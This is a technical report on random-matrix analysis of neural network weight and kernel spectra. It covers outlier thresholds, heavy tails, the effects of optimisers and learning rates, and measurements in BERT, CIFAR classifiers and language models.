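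More data can have the same effect as a stronger signal. The neglected terms of order 1/d contribute about n/d² to the variance of the eigenvalues, which no longer vanishes when the number of examples grows like the square of the input dimension. The kernel then behaves like a quadratic polynomial of the inner products between inputs. With 15,000 examples, 150 input dimensions and an r² of 6.25, Cranston and colleagues found an outlier aligned with the labels after projecting out the many irrelevant outliers. A strong learned direction in the weights can also expose the quadratic term, as the next section explains. All these effects require a nonzero b₂. With a tanh activation, b₂ is zero, so the kernel's outliers do not separate the classes at any signal strength.

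A kernel can have an outlier whose eigenvector matches the labels even when the weights are still random. This weakens a common test for learning, in which such an outlier is taken as strong evidence that training has found the task's structure. Alignment in a trained kernel is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the alignment before training.

### The initial spectrum as the reference

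The deformed law could in principle replace the MP law as the null hypothesis for kernels, but it requires the data spectrum and the coefficients of the activation, leaves out the outliers, and can fail for the NTK on real images. Wang and colleagues use the computed kernel of the untrained network as their reference, which avoids all these problems.

The three types are then defined relative to the initial spectrum. A kernel has an invariant bulk if its sorted eigenvalues match the initial ones, whatever shape those had. The invariance theorem uses the same comparison. A kernel has a bulk plus spike if a new outlier has appeared or an existing one has moved clearly away from its initial position. It is heavy-tailed if the upper end of the spectrum has stretched relative to the initial one. Features already present at initialization, such as a long tail inherited from the data or the outlier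 of an uncentred ReLU, do not count by themselves.

Both kernels must come from the same examples. The variance in the formula above is proportional to n, so a different sample size changes the bulk even if the network stays the same. For the student, the variance is 3.06 with all 2,000 examples and 0.77 with 500. An analyst who compared a trained kernel on 2,000 examples with an initial kernel on 500 would see a large broadening unrelated to training.

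If nobody saved the initial weights but the initialisation distribution is known, a new draw from it can replace them, as with weight matrices. For a fine-tuned model, the natural starting point is the pretrained network, so the spectral types describe what fine-tuning changed.

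## How learned structure passes from weights to kernels

A weight matrix and the kernel computed from it can belong to different types because the kernel also depends on the inputs and the activation function. Suppose the data have one strong direction, and training only rotates the student network's first-layer weights until their leading singular vector points along it. This rotation leaves the weight eigenvalues unchanged. But the scaled weights multiply the squared length of a vector in a typical direction by 1.5, and in their leading direction by 4.95, so the strong direction's contribution to the conjugate kernel (CK) more than triples. Conversely, the weights can gain an outlier that does not appear in the kernel's spectrum.

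### A second threshold

Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, follow a weight outlier through the activation function. They start from noise plus one learned direction of strength θ and compute the CK on fresh Gaussian inputs. The activation φ has mean 0, variance 1 and zero average curvature, as a rescaled tanh does. The signal passes through it by way of the coefficient

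b_σ = E[φ′(ξ)], where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable.

This is the average slope of the activation, called b₁ in the previous section. The calculation has three steps:

1. An eigenvalue λ of the scaled weights becomes an eigenvalue Λ = (1 − b_σ²) + b_σ²λ of the features' covariance matrix.
2. The CK estimates this covariance from only n inputs, which adds sampling noise. An outlier survives the noise if (h/n) times the average of t²/(Λ − t)² is below 1, where t runs over the bulk of the covariance spectrum.
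3. A surviving outlier appears in the CK at Λ multiplied by (n/h + A), where A is the average of t/(Λ − t).

For the student network, with 1,500 hidden units, 1,000 inputs and 2,000 fresh examples, the formulas give these values:

| Signal strength θ | Largest weight eigenvalue | Largest CK eigenvalue | Squared overlap, weights | Squared overlap, CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 (bulk edge) | 9.2 (bulk edge) | 0 | 0 |
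| 1.41 | 5.25 | 9.2 (bulk edge) | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.88 | 10.3 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 11.67 | 15.9 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The weight overlap is with the learned direction itself. The CK overlap is with the list of the inputs' components along that direction.

The second row corresponds to an earlier estimate that an update of norm 1.41 is enough to fit the student's 2,000 labels. If the whole update lay along one direction, the weights would have a bulk plus spike, while the CK on fresh inputs would keep an invariant bulk. This is because the weight outlier appears once θ exceeds 1.11, but the CK outlier appears only above 1.46. The CK threshold falls as the number of inputs grows, from about 1.86 with 500 inputs to 1.17 with 20,000, so a CK outlier may be missing only because the sample was small.

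If b_σ is zero, Λ equals 1 whatever λ is, and no weight outlier of bounded strength reaches the kernel.

Wang, Wu and Fan prove their result for a two-layer network after a fixed number of gradient steps on the first layer, confirming a conjecture of Ba and colleagues. In this early stage, only the sum of the learning rates matters, so five steps at 0.2 have the same effect as one step at 1. In simulations, the alignment between the leading CK eigenvector and the labels rose with the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of training examples, as predicted. The theorem requires the kernel to be computed on inputs not used in training. The formulas need not hold on the training inputs, because the trained weights depend on them.

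### Signals that fade with depth

In a deeper network, the same steps repeat at every layer, with the previous layer's kernel in place of the weight spectrum. Wang, Wu and Fan analyse this for random weights, with data made of noise plus a few cluster directions. Each layer first moves the outliers toward 1 and then adds sampling noise. An outlier below the threshold set by the ratio n/h disappears into the bulk and cannot return in a later layer. Each layer also multiplies the squared overlap between a surviving outlier's eigenvector and its cluster direction by a factor below 1.

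One of their examples has 5,000 data points, 15,000 inputs, 15,000 units per layer and a rescaled arctan activation. The data contain three signals, with strengths 2, 1.18 and 1, all of which produce outliers in the data matrix. According to the formulas, the weakest signal's outlier disappears in the first hidden layer and the next weakest's in the second, so only the strongest signal's outlier remains. Its squared overlap falls from 0.90 in the data to 0.80 in the first hidden layer and 0.70 in the second.

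Wider layers lose less, because n/h is smaller and the noise is weaker. Training can also reverse the decline. After 50 steps of gradient descent on a tanh network, the alignment between the leading eigenvector and the class labels could increase from layer to layer. A new outlier in a deep layer's CK may therefore reflect structure that was already in the data but that the random layers had obscured. The theorem covers only random layers, so it provides a baseline for this comparison but does not describe the trained spectrum.

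### One weight outlier, several kernel outliers

When the signal is stronger, the curvature of the activation also affects the CK. The signal shifts the pre-activation of hidden unit i by θ·aᵢ·s, where s is the input's component along the learned direction and aᵢ is typically of size 1/√h. Like the shift from a cluster centre in the XOR data, this changes the unit's output by a linear and a quadratic term. Averaged over the hidden units, the linear term adds a rank-one matrix to the CK, with an eigenvalue of about b_σ²θ²·(n/h) times the mean of s². The quadratic term adds another signal, which is proportional to the average curvature c_σ = E[φ″(ξ)] and has squared strength of order θ⁴/h. This second signal vanishes as the width grows if θ stays bounded, but becomes comparable to the bulk when θ grows like h^(1/4).

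Cranston and colleagues study exactly this case, with θ = θ₀·h^(1/4), on their XOR data, where clusters on the same axis share a label. The learned direction lies along one of the two axes. They prove that the bulk of the CK keeps its untrained shape, the deformed Marchenko–Pastur law. If b_σ is non-zero, the largest eigenvalue is approximately

b_σ²·θ₀²·(n/h)·(1 + r²/2)·√h,

where r² is the signal-to-noise ratio of the data and 1 + r²/2 is the mean of s². If b_σ is zero, this outlier is absent. The growth with √h is not something the kernel adds: the planted signal's own squared strength is θ₀²√h, so the weight outlier grows at the same rate.

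This large outlier doesn't help with the XOR task, because its eigenvector aligns with s. As with random weights, only the quadratic signal can reveal the labels. Cranston and colleagues tested this with 8,000 examples, 8,000 hidden units, 4,000 inputs, an r² of 36, a rescaled ReLU and θ = 5. In this setting, the weight outlier lies near 28, and the leading formula gives a largest CK eigenvalue near 350. After they projected out the direction of s, two outliers remained, and the eigenvector of the second separated the classes.

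Another experiment used weights from a 20-layer network trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. After 50 steps, its first-layer weights had outliers. With those weights, the CK of the XOR data had four outliers, and the fourth eigenvector matched the XOR labels, although the network had not been trained on the XOR task. This may be because one of the XOR axes weights all the inputs equally. For images, that direction measures overall brightness, which a classifier may well use. Whatever the cause, an outlier aligned with a set of labels does not prove that the network was trained on those labels.

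Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, derive kernel outliers from an actual gradient step instead of a planted signal. The step size grows like n^ω, with ω between 0 and 1/2. The weight update remains close to rank one, but the features gain a separate term for each power of s. Relative to the noise, the k-th term grows like n^(kω − (k−1)/2), so it stands out when ω exceeds (k−1)/(2k):

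| Exponent ω of the step size | Kernel outliers | Powers of s in their eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | s |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | s, s² |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | s, s², s³ |

This assumes that the activation's matching coefficients are non-zero. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 500 hidden units, a shifted ReLU and ω = 0.29, two singular values of the feature matrix separated from the rest, as predicted.

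The extra outliers affect what the network can learn. Moniri and colleagues refit the last layer after the step and prove that the first outlier helps only with the linear part of the teacher, while the second also lets the network learn the quadratic part. They compared two teachers with the same linear part, one with added noise and the other with a quadratic term of equal variance. As the step size grew, the errors fell together until ω reached 1/4 and then separated, because only the second teacher had a quadratic part to learn. The step does not help the network learn a teacher with no linear part.

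This work leaves the exact boundaries between the rows open. For a planted direction, Cranston and colleagues' choice of θ corresponds to the boundary at 1/4. As ω approaches 1/2, the number of outliers grows without limit, and Moniri and colleagues leave the limiting spectrum at 1/2 as an open problem. A single weight outlier might then accompany a kernel whose outliers and bulk are not clearly separated. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) uses a related model to analyse a large step and finds that the updated features can express non-polynomial functions of the learned direction.

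### Tails in features and in the weights fitted to them

The relation between tails in the weights and tails in the kernel depends on whether the weights come before or after the features. First-layer weights produce the features, and in the formula for Λ a large weight eigenvalue becomes a large covariance eigenvalue. A power-law tail in these weights should therefore pass to the CK with the same exponent, although this is an extrapolation because Wang, Wu and Fan assume a bounded bulk. Last-layer weights are fitted to the features, and for them the relation is reversed.

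Suppose the features have a singular value s along some direction and the labels have a component of size 1 along it. To reproduce that component, the last layer needs a weight of 1/s. If s is 10, the kernel eigenvalue is s² = 100 and the contribution to the weight spectrum is 1/s² = 0.01. If s is 0.1, the kernel eigenvalue is 0.01 and the contribution is 100. The largest weight eigenvalues therefore come from the smallest kernel eigenvalues. Hodgkinson and colleagues use the general form of this relation, W = Φ⁺Y, to derive a weight spectrum from their model of the feature matrix Φ.

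Their Theorem 4.3 gives the spectrum of the kernel ΦΦᵀ itself. Leaving the labels aside, its density is

ρ(x) = x⁻²·ρ_HTMP(1/x),

where ρ_HTMP is the density of the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law, with parameters κ and γ. At the top of the spectrum, ρ follows a power law, x^(−α), with exponent

α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1).

Near zero it follows an *inverse-gamma law*, the distribution of the reciprocal of a gamma variable:

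ρ(x) ∝ x^(−1 − κ/2 − κ/(2γ)) · e^(−β/x), for some positive constant β.

The factor e^(−β/x) makes very small kernel eigenvalues extremely rare. Taking reciprocals turns this factor into the exponential that truncates the tail of the weight spectrum. The kernel's power law corresponds to the smallest weight eigenvalues.

With κ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the kernel density falls off as x⁻², while the weight density falls off as x²e^(−2x). Doubling a large kernel eigenvalue divides the density by 4. In the weight formula, doubling x from 2 to 4 divides the density by about 14, and doubling it from 4 to 8 divides it by about 750. A heavy kernel tail can also arise without the model's special structure. When κ is infinite and γ is 1, the ordinary MP density is infinite at zero, so the distribution of reciprocal eigenvalues has a tail with α = 1.5.

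The labels affect the kernel spectrum through their covariance matrix Σ = YYᵀ. By the theorem, the full kernel spectrum is μ_Σ ⊠ ρ, the free multiplicative convolution of ρ with the spectrum μ_Σ of Σ. If μ_Σ has a heavier power-law tail than ρ, the kernel spectrum has the same tail exponent as μ_Σ.

The relation W = Φ⁺Y gives the smallest-norm last layer that fits the labels exactly. A ridge penalty μ weakens this relation by changing the weight required along a feature direction with singular value s from 1/s to s/(s² + μ). For μ = 0.01 and s = 0.01, the weight falls from 100 to about 1, so the weakest feature directions no longer give the largest weights. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent fits these directions last. The largest weights also depend on the labels. If feature learning has aligned the leading directions with the labels, the weak directions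 have little left to fit.

Hodgkinson and colleagues prove the two tail formulas for their assumed joint density of the eigenvalues, not for features that training produces. The convolution requires eigenvectors randomly oriented relative to those of Σ, and the proof inserts a random rotation to guarantee this, but the model attributes a small κ to rigid, non-random eigenvectors. Also, with ten classes and 1,000 examples, Σ has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, so the convolution formula, taken literally, would place at least 99% of the kernel's eigenvalues at zero. The power law and the inverse-gamma edge are therefore predictions to compare with measured kernels, since no one has proved that training produces them.

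### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the sum of the CK and a first-layer term, which multiplies each x·z/d by an average involving the activation's derivative. An outlier in the CK can therefore also appear in the NTK, but only if it lies outside the NTK's wider bulk.

A rough estimate suggests this part transmits little of a moderate weight outlier. The signal changes the average by terms of order 1/h, in a rank-one pattern such as s·s′/h, where s and s′ are the two inputs' components along the learned direction. In the CK, such a pattern adds up to one large eigenvalue, but here it multiplies the data matrix entry by entry, which only rescales that matrix's rows and columns. For the student, the data matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 5.8 and the largest s² among 2,000 inputs is about 12, so the pattern can contribute at most 5.8 × 12/1,500 ≈ 0.05 times θ²c_σ².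 This estimate holds the second layer fixed, whereas ordinary training changes it.

Exact predictions are available for deep linear networks, where the derivative is always 1. For two layers the NTK is

NTK(x, z) = (Wx)·(Wz)/(hd) + (‖v‖²/h)·(x·z/d),

so a weight outlier enters the first term directly. Lauditi and colleagues use their theory of weight outliers to predict the largest NTK eigenvalue during training. Once the outlier has left the bulk, this eigenvalue grows almost identically at every width under μP, while under the student's 1/√h scaling it depends strongly on width. It also limits the learning rate. A step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so the error grows once ηλ exceeds 2. The predicted eigenvalue accounts for the largest stable learning rate that they measured.

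Hodgkinson and colleagues extend their tail formulas to the NTK of nonlinear networks through a linear approximation that absorbs the activation's derivative into the matrix of gradients. A second derivation avoids the approximation but leaves an extra factor that depends on the curvature of the regulariser, and they conjecture that this factor barely affects the spectrum. Existing theory also describes NTK outliers in deep random networks with clustered data, but Cranston and colleagues point out that it first takes the width to infinity, which removes the finite-width noise that a kernel outlier must exceed.

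## The classification applied to trained kernels

The formulas for trained kernels cover one gradient step, a planted direction or an assumed density. For networks trained to the end, the evidence comes from measurement. Wang and colleagues trained the student network from the first section four times, with the same starting weights and the same data (n = 2,000, h = 1,500, d = 1,000). Only the optimiser and the learning rate changed:

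| Training method | Learning rate | Type | Test error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 5.0 | Invariant bulk | 0.364 | 0.636 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Invariant bulk | 0.369 | 0.606 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk plus spike | 0.238 | 0.761 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 | 0.788 |
| Lazy benchmark | – | – | 0.319 | 0.681 |

R² is the share of the labels' variance that the network explains on new data.

Both runs with invariant spectra did worse than the lazy benchmark. Wang and colleagues place these runs in the lazy regime, but a network that stayed exactly lazy would reach the benchmark's solution and have the same error. Training probably changed the kernel in ways that the eigenvalue histograms do not show, and these changes made the predictions slightly worse.

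The initial neural tangent kernel (NTK) has a Frobenius norm of about 160, by the row-sum argument used for untrained kernels. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the norm of the difference between the trained and initial NTK reaches roughly 15 in the two invariant runs, 60 in the spiked run and 150 in the Adam run. The Hoffman–Wielandt inequality therefore limits the typical eigenvalue shift to about 0.3, 1.3 and 3.4, respectively. The initial eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so only the Adam run moved the kernel far enough to reshape the whole spectrum.

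The type in the table is a summary of three matrices, which did not always behave alike:

| Run | Weights W | Conjugate kernel (CK) | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, 5.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SGD, 0.1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SGD, 22 | Same bulk, one outlier | Same bulk, one outlier | First-layer part shrinks and gains a clear outlier |
| Adam, 0.092 | Heavier tail, several outliers | Heavy tail | Heavy tail |

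The leading eigenvectors also differed. After GD, they had no visible relation to the teacher's direction β or to the labels. After SGD at 22, the leading singular vector of W aligned with β, and the leading eigenvectors of both kernels aligned with the labels. After Adam, which gave the lowest test error, no single leading vector aligned strongly.

### Learning rates and the limit of stability

Of the two learning rates, 5 for GD and 22 for SGD, only the second is close to the highest that training can tolerate. The loss is an average over examples, so the error along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows only if ηλ/n exceeds 2. For the largest initial eigenvalue, about 14, the learning rate η would have to exceed 2n/λ = 4,000/14, or about 285.

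An SGD step depends on the kernel matrix of its own batch. Wang and colleagues report a batch size of 32 for a companion run at a learning rate of 24. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for 32 examples is about 2.9, which puts the limit on the learning rate at 64/2.9, or about 22. This agrees with their observation that the training loss no longer falls steadily at rates above 22.

The bulk stays invariant because the steps are small, not because the optimizer is GD. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate of full-batch GD to the highest value at which it still converged, the weights gained an outlier that aligned strongly with β. None of the learning rates they tried produced a heavy tail. R² never exceeded about 0.65, compared with 0.68 for the lazy benchmark, so a network can gain an aligned outlier and still predict worse than its initial kernel.

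### The NTK in the spiked run

The label "bulk plus spike" describes W and the CK well in the run at 22, but it does not describe the NTK. The NTK's first-layer part scales with the squared second-layer weights vᵢ², which affect neither W nor the CK. If training lowered the average vᵢ² by 20%, every eigenvalue of this part would shrink by 20%, while the bulks of W and the CK could stay the same. A change in the slopes φ′ could also shrink this part, but it would normally alter the CK too, so the second-layer weights are the more likely cause.

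Wang and colleagues interpret the shrinkage as a sign that the network reached a flatter minimum, where the loss changes slowly as the weights vary. The connection is sound in principle, because once the network fits its data exactly, the curvature of the loss has the same non-zero eigenvalues as NTK/n. They compare the shrinkage to the "catapult" effect, in which a very large learning rate first increases the loss and then moves the weights to a flatter region. In the companion run at 24, the loss did rise before it fell, but the largest eigenvalue of the NTK also rose, from about 14 to about 19. The loss can therefore become flatter in most directions and steeper in the one the network has learned.

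### One optimiser, three types

Further runs by Wang and colleagues contradict the idea that each optimiser has its own spectrum type, which Adam's heavy tail in the main experiment might suggest. The following runs all use a softplus student and a tanh teacher, the reverse of the main experiment, so their errors are not directly comparable with those in the first table.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Layers trained | Hidden units | Result | Test error |
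|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam at 0.09 for 4 passes, then SGD at 0.0005 for 100 | Both | 1,500 | Heavy tail | 0.225 |
| Adam at 0.002 for 700 passes | Both | 1,500 | One outlier | 0.240 |
| Adam at 0.001 | First only | 3,000 | Invariant bulk | 0.362 |
| AdaGrad at 0.5 | Both | 1,500 | Heavy tail and outliers | 0.236 |

AdaGrad, like Adam, rescales each weight's step, but it uses the sum of all past squared gradients instead of a recent average.

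Step size explains much of the difference between the Adam runs. At a learning rate of 0.09, the first step covers more than twice the distance needed to fit the labels, and much of that movement is in directions unnecessary for the task. At 0.002, the first step has a scaled norm of only 0.08, so training takes many small steps and the direction can be corrected after each one.

The tail in the combined run formed during the four passes with Adam or soon after, and the remaining passes with small-step SGD did not remove it. By the perturbation argument, small steps barely change most eigenvalues, whether the starting spectrum is noise or already heavy-tailed. The spectral type of a finished network can therefore reflect a short early phase of training, and an analyst who knew only the final optimiser would have expected an invariant bulk in this run.

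In the third run, the second layer is frozen and Adam leaves the spectra unchanged. But this run also has twice as many hidden units and the lowest learning rate of the three, and either could explain the result. To isolate the effect of freezing the second layer, one would have to freeze it at the original width and a learning rate of 0.09.

The run with a single outlier and the AdaGrad run with a heavy tail had almost the same test error, 0.240 and 0.236, so two networks can evidently solve the same task about equally well with different types of spectra. In the slow Adam run, the leading vectors aligned strongly with β and the labels, but none did in the AdaGrad run.

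### Kernel–target alignment

Alignment with one eigenvector misses structure that is spread over several. *Kernel–target alignment* (KTA) uses the whole kernel. If y is the list of training labels, then

KTA = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm. In terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ and the cosines cᵢ between the labels and the eigenvectors, this is

KTA = Σ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²).

KTA is 1 if K is a multiple of yyᵀ, so that the kernel contains only the labels. For the identity matrix with 2,000 examples, it is 1/√2000, or about 0.02. If the network's output starts near zero, the errors are close to y, and the squared error initially falls at a rate proportional to the numerator, yᵀKy. Among kernels with the same Frobenius norm, the one with the highest KTA therefore gives the fastest initial learning.

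Wang and colleagues tracked the KTA of the CK in three of the four main runs (GD, SGD at 22 and Adam). The plotted values range from about 0.05 to 0.30, and Adam's is the highest at the end of training, even though Adam's leading eigenvector does not align strongly with the labels. This is possible because KTA weights each squared cosine by its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 100 with a squared cosine of 0.2 adds 20 to the numerator, while an eigenvalue of 12 with a squared cosine of 0.6 adds only 7.2. Adam's largest CK eigenvalues reach about 100, compared with about 9 before training, and several of their eigenvectors can each align partly with the labels.

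The spectrum also limits KTA, which cannot exceed the kernel's largest eigenvalue divided by its Frobenius norm. For the student's initial CK, this limit is about 9.2/90, or 0.10. Rotating the eigenvectors toward the labels without changing the spectrum cannot raise KTA above this limit. Values near 0.30 require larger leading eigenvalues.

High KTA does not guarantee good prediction, because the training labels contain noise and a kernel that aligns with the noise also scores well. Wang and colleagues note that alignment speeds up training but can help or hurt generalisation.

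### A small network on real images

For a test on real data, Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images and compared the spectrum of its NTK before and after training. With GD, the spectrum stayed the same and the test accuracy was 79%. With SGD, the tail became heavier and the accuracy was 84%. With Adam, the tail was heavier still and the accuracy was 86.4%.

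The order matches the student–teacher experiment, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The student networks in the main runs fitted their training data almost exactly. Here, the GD network's training accuracy also stopped near 80%, so its spectrum may have stayed the same because training was incomplete. GD made about 400 updates at a learning rate of 0.008. If SGD used all 10,000 training images of the two classes in batches of 32, its 300 passes amounted to more than 90,000 updates at a rate of 0.001. Summed over all updates, SGD's learning rate would then be about 30 times GD's. SGD also used momentum, which increases the difference.

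An analyst who saw only the trained GD network might also take the outliers that its NTK had before training for learned features.

### Fine-tuning BERT

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT to classify tweets from the Sentiment140 collection as positive or negative. They tracked the CK because the NTK of such a large model was impractical to compute. Test accuracy rose from 49% before fine-tuning to 82% after one pass and 84% after twelve.

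The CK was heavy-tailed from the start, with several outliers. Its bulk contracted and then expanded, and its largest eigenvalue fell before it rose. The leading eigenvector became more aligned with the labels, even while the largest eigenvalue was falling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model unlearns features from pretraining and then learns new ones for the tweets.

A simpler explanation is possible. If all the tweets have similar features, the CK has a large outlier along the constant vector, as with an uncentred activation. When the two classes are balanced, this vector carries no information about the labels. Fine-tuning could shrink the outlier until the direction that separates the classes becomes the leading one. The largest eigenvalue would then fall and rise again, and the alignment would increase, without the model unlearning anything useful. Subtracting the average feature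 vector before computing the kernel would distinguish the two explanations.

The initial heavy tail could also come from the data, although Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that BERT was adequately trained. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove that when Gaussian inputs have covariance eigenvalues that fall off as a power of their rank, a random layer with a polynomial activation preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the polynomial's degree. Their result covers the unbounded data spectra that Fan and Wang's theorem excludes. Running an untrained BERT on the same tweets would show how much of the tail comes from pretraining.

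Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one doesn't clearly identify the fine-tuned model's type, because the bulk has contracted after the first pass and none of the three types describes a contraction.

### VGG and ResNet kernels

Hodgkinson and colleagues measured the NTK of three larger image classifiers, VGG11 (9.2 million parameters), ResNet9 (4.8 million) and ResNet18 (11.1 million). They used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images because the matrix has one row for every combination of image and class, which already makes 10,000 rows. The matrix for a classifier trained on ImageNet would not fit in the memory of most data centres. They trained the networks on the same 1,000 images, so that no other data could affect the spectrum, and all three reached 100% training accuracy.

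Before training, the weight matrices followed the MP law, but the NTK spectra were already heavy-tailed. The inverse-gamma law fitted these spectra across the whole range, with a power-law exponent α below 2. Classifying by shape would therefore label the weights as noise and the kernel as heavy-tailed in the same untrained network.

After training, each spectrum had two humps instead of one, so the bulk was not invariant. No isolated eigenvalue explains the change, and the upper tail changed little. The spectra do not fit any of the three types when compared with the initial spectrum either, because the types describe the top of the spectrum and most of the change here was lower down.

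Hodgkinson and colleagues emphasise that both humps follow the inverse-gamma law near their lower ends, as their model of trained features predicts. The measurements support the predicted shape, but they are not evidence that training causes it, because the same law fitted the untrained networks. Those networks had used no labels, so the shape must come at least partly from the architecture, the images or the initialisation.

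### Activation spectra in large language models

For language models, researchers usually compute the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which has one row per feature instead of the CK's one row per example. If the activations are centred, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the CK, up to a scale factor. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) comes closest to the CK, because it uses the last layer's representation of the last token.

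These studies fit eigenvalues to λⱼ ∝ j^(−a), where j is the rank, and usually call the exponent alpha. This report calls it the *rank exponent* a, to distinguish it from the density exponent α used for weight spectra. The two are related by α = 1 + 1/a, so a = 0.5 corresponds to α = 3 and a = 1 to α = 2. A heavier tail has a larger a and a smaller α.

The rank exponent a determines how many directions a layer uses. In a layer with 3,072 directions, 80% of the variance lies in the leading 64% of directions if a = 0.5, the leading 18% if a = 1, and the leading 4% if a = 1.2. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes a sharp transition near a = 1.2, but summing the power law directly gives a more gradual change.

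Some researchers still use the MP law as the reference for activations. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats eigenvalues inside the MP bulk as noise and outliers as structured, task-relevant directions. However, the student's untrained CK already had many eigenvalues beyond the MP edge, and real text has much stronger correlations than Gaussian inputs.

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) compare trained models with one another. They trained GPT-style models with 12, 36 and 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters, at several batch sizes. Models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had systematically different activation spectra. The spectra were much more alike when only the random seed differed, so chance does not explain the differences between batch sizes. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size,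 which rules out poor tuning as the cause but means that learning rate and batch size changed together.

They then tested whether the spectrum early in training predicts how many tokens of text a model needs to reach a target loss. They measured the rank exponent over a limited range of ranks, 100 to 200 in the 12-layer models and higher in deeper ones. Models with a smaller exponent needed fewer tokens. The rank correlation within a model family averaged 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones. Each family contains only a few batch sizes, and four runs would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24, but the pattern recurs across many families. In the 36-layer models, the correlation was strongest in the deepest layer measured and weak or inconsistent in early and middle layers.

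The more efficient models had lighter tails over this range, as measured by α. This seems to conflict with the heavy-tailed student's success, but the range excludes the 100 largest eigenvalues, where the student's learned directions would be. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, also report the opposite relation: rank exponents rose across layers and during fine-tuning, and larger exponents went with better generalisation. Their comparison covers finished models and fine-tuning, whereas the one here covers early training at different batch sizes. Calling a tail "heavier" or "lighter" therefore means little without the range of ranks, the layer and the stage of training.

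The optimiser also affected the spectrum in these models. Liu and colleagues found that batch size changed the spectrum under both Adam and Muon, but more under Muon. Muon also concentrated more of the variance in the leading eigenvalues. Pang and colleagues had found lighter tails in the weights of models trained with Muon than with another optimiser. The two results are compatible because the activations depend on the text as well as the weights.

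### NTK measurements in language models

NTK measurements in language models are rarer and cover only small samples. *Spectral Reach* (2026) computes the kernel of a Llama model with 3.8 million parameters for a single short story, using 256 positions in the text and 40 vocabulary entries, which gives 10,240 rows. The analysis multiplies each normalised eigenvalue by a squared projection onto its eigenvector and sums the products, much as in the numerator of KTA. After training, the projections had shifted moderately toward smaller eigenvalues. One would expect this shift in a network's remaining error, since gradient descent removes error fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

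The eigenvectors can also be used to identify what a network has learned. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found that in networks trained on modular addition, the leading NTK eigenvectors aligned with the periodic functions that researchers already knew these networks use. The alignment rose fastest near the onset of grokking, the sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In the pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the activations did. Because grammar also shapes the text itself, a comparison with an untrained Gemma would help show how much of this match the model had learned.

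## What the type says about task difficulty and test accuracy

Meng and Yao found heavy tails mostly where the task was hard and test accuracy was low. In Martin and Mahoney's line of work, heavy tails are considered a mark of a well-trained network. Both claims can be true, because the first is about differences between tasks and the second is about differences between networks that perform the same task. A heavy tail by itself therefore doesn't show whether the task was hard or the network is well trained.

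### Classes of Gaussian data

Meng and Yao used artificial data to control how hard a classification task is. Each example is its class's mean vector plus standard Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average distance between class means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. In one data set, every class mean contains the same two values in a different random order. In the other, all class means are equally far apart. The tasks have 2, 5 or 8 classes, with 7,500 training examples per class.

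They trained two ReLU networks on these tasks. The deeper one takes 100 inputs and has hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 384 and 192 units. The shallower one takes 2,048 inputs and has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Training used SGD with a batch size of 64 and lasted 248 epochs.

As the classes moved apart, the final spectra changed from heavy-tailed (HT) through bulk transition (BT) to light-tailed (LT). Some layers were already BT or LT at the weakest signal, but none changed in the opposite direction. The border between BT and LT is the easier one to interpret, because it does not depend on the class outliers. For the deeper network's 1,024 by 512 matrix, the LT type began at these distances between classes:

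| Number of classes | Shuffled class means | Equally distant class means | Accuracy of an ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 97% |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 97% |

The border falls at almost the same distance in both data sets, although their class means look quite different. With more classes, the means must be farther apart before the bulk returns to the MP shape, but the accuracy of an ideal classifier at the border hardly changes. This supports Meng and Yao's conclusion that task difficulty drives the change, and that extra classes favour heavy tails because they make the task harder. At a distance of 3.4, the two-class network has an LT spectrum, while the eight-class network still has a BT spectrum and classifies only 76% of new examples correctly. In the shallower network, the borders for the two data sets differ more, at 4.5 and 4.0 for eight classes.

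The heavier tails with eight classes may come partly from longer training. Eight classes have four times as many examples as two, so 248 passes through the data take about 232,000 training steps instead of 58,000.

Memorisation is a likely reason for the tails. The network needs little more than the K−1 directions that separate the classes when they are far apart, but no small set of directions can fit all the labels when they overlap. Training accuracy still approached 100% with overlapping classes, so the network must have memorised individual examples. This takes many additional directions, which can merge into a tail.

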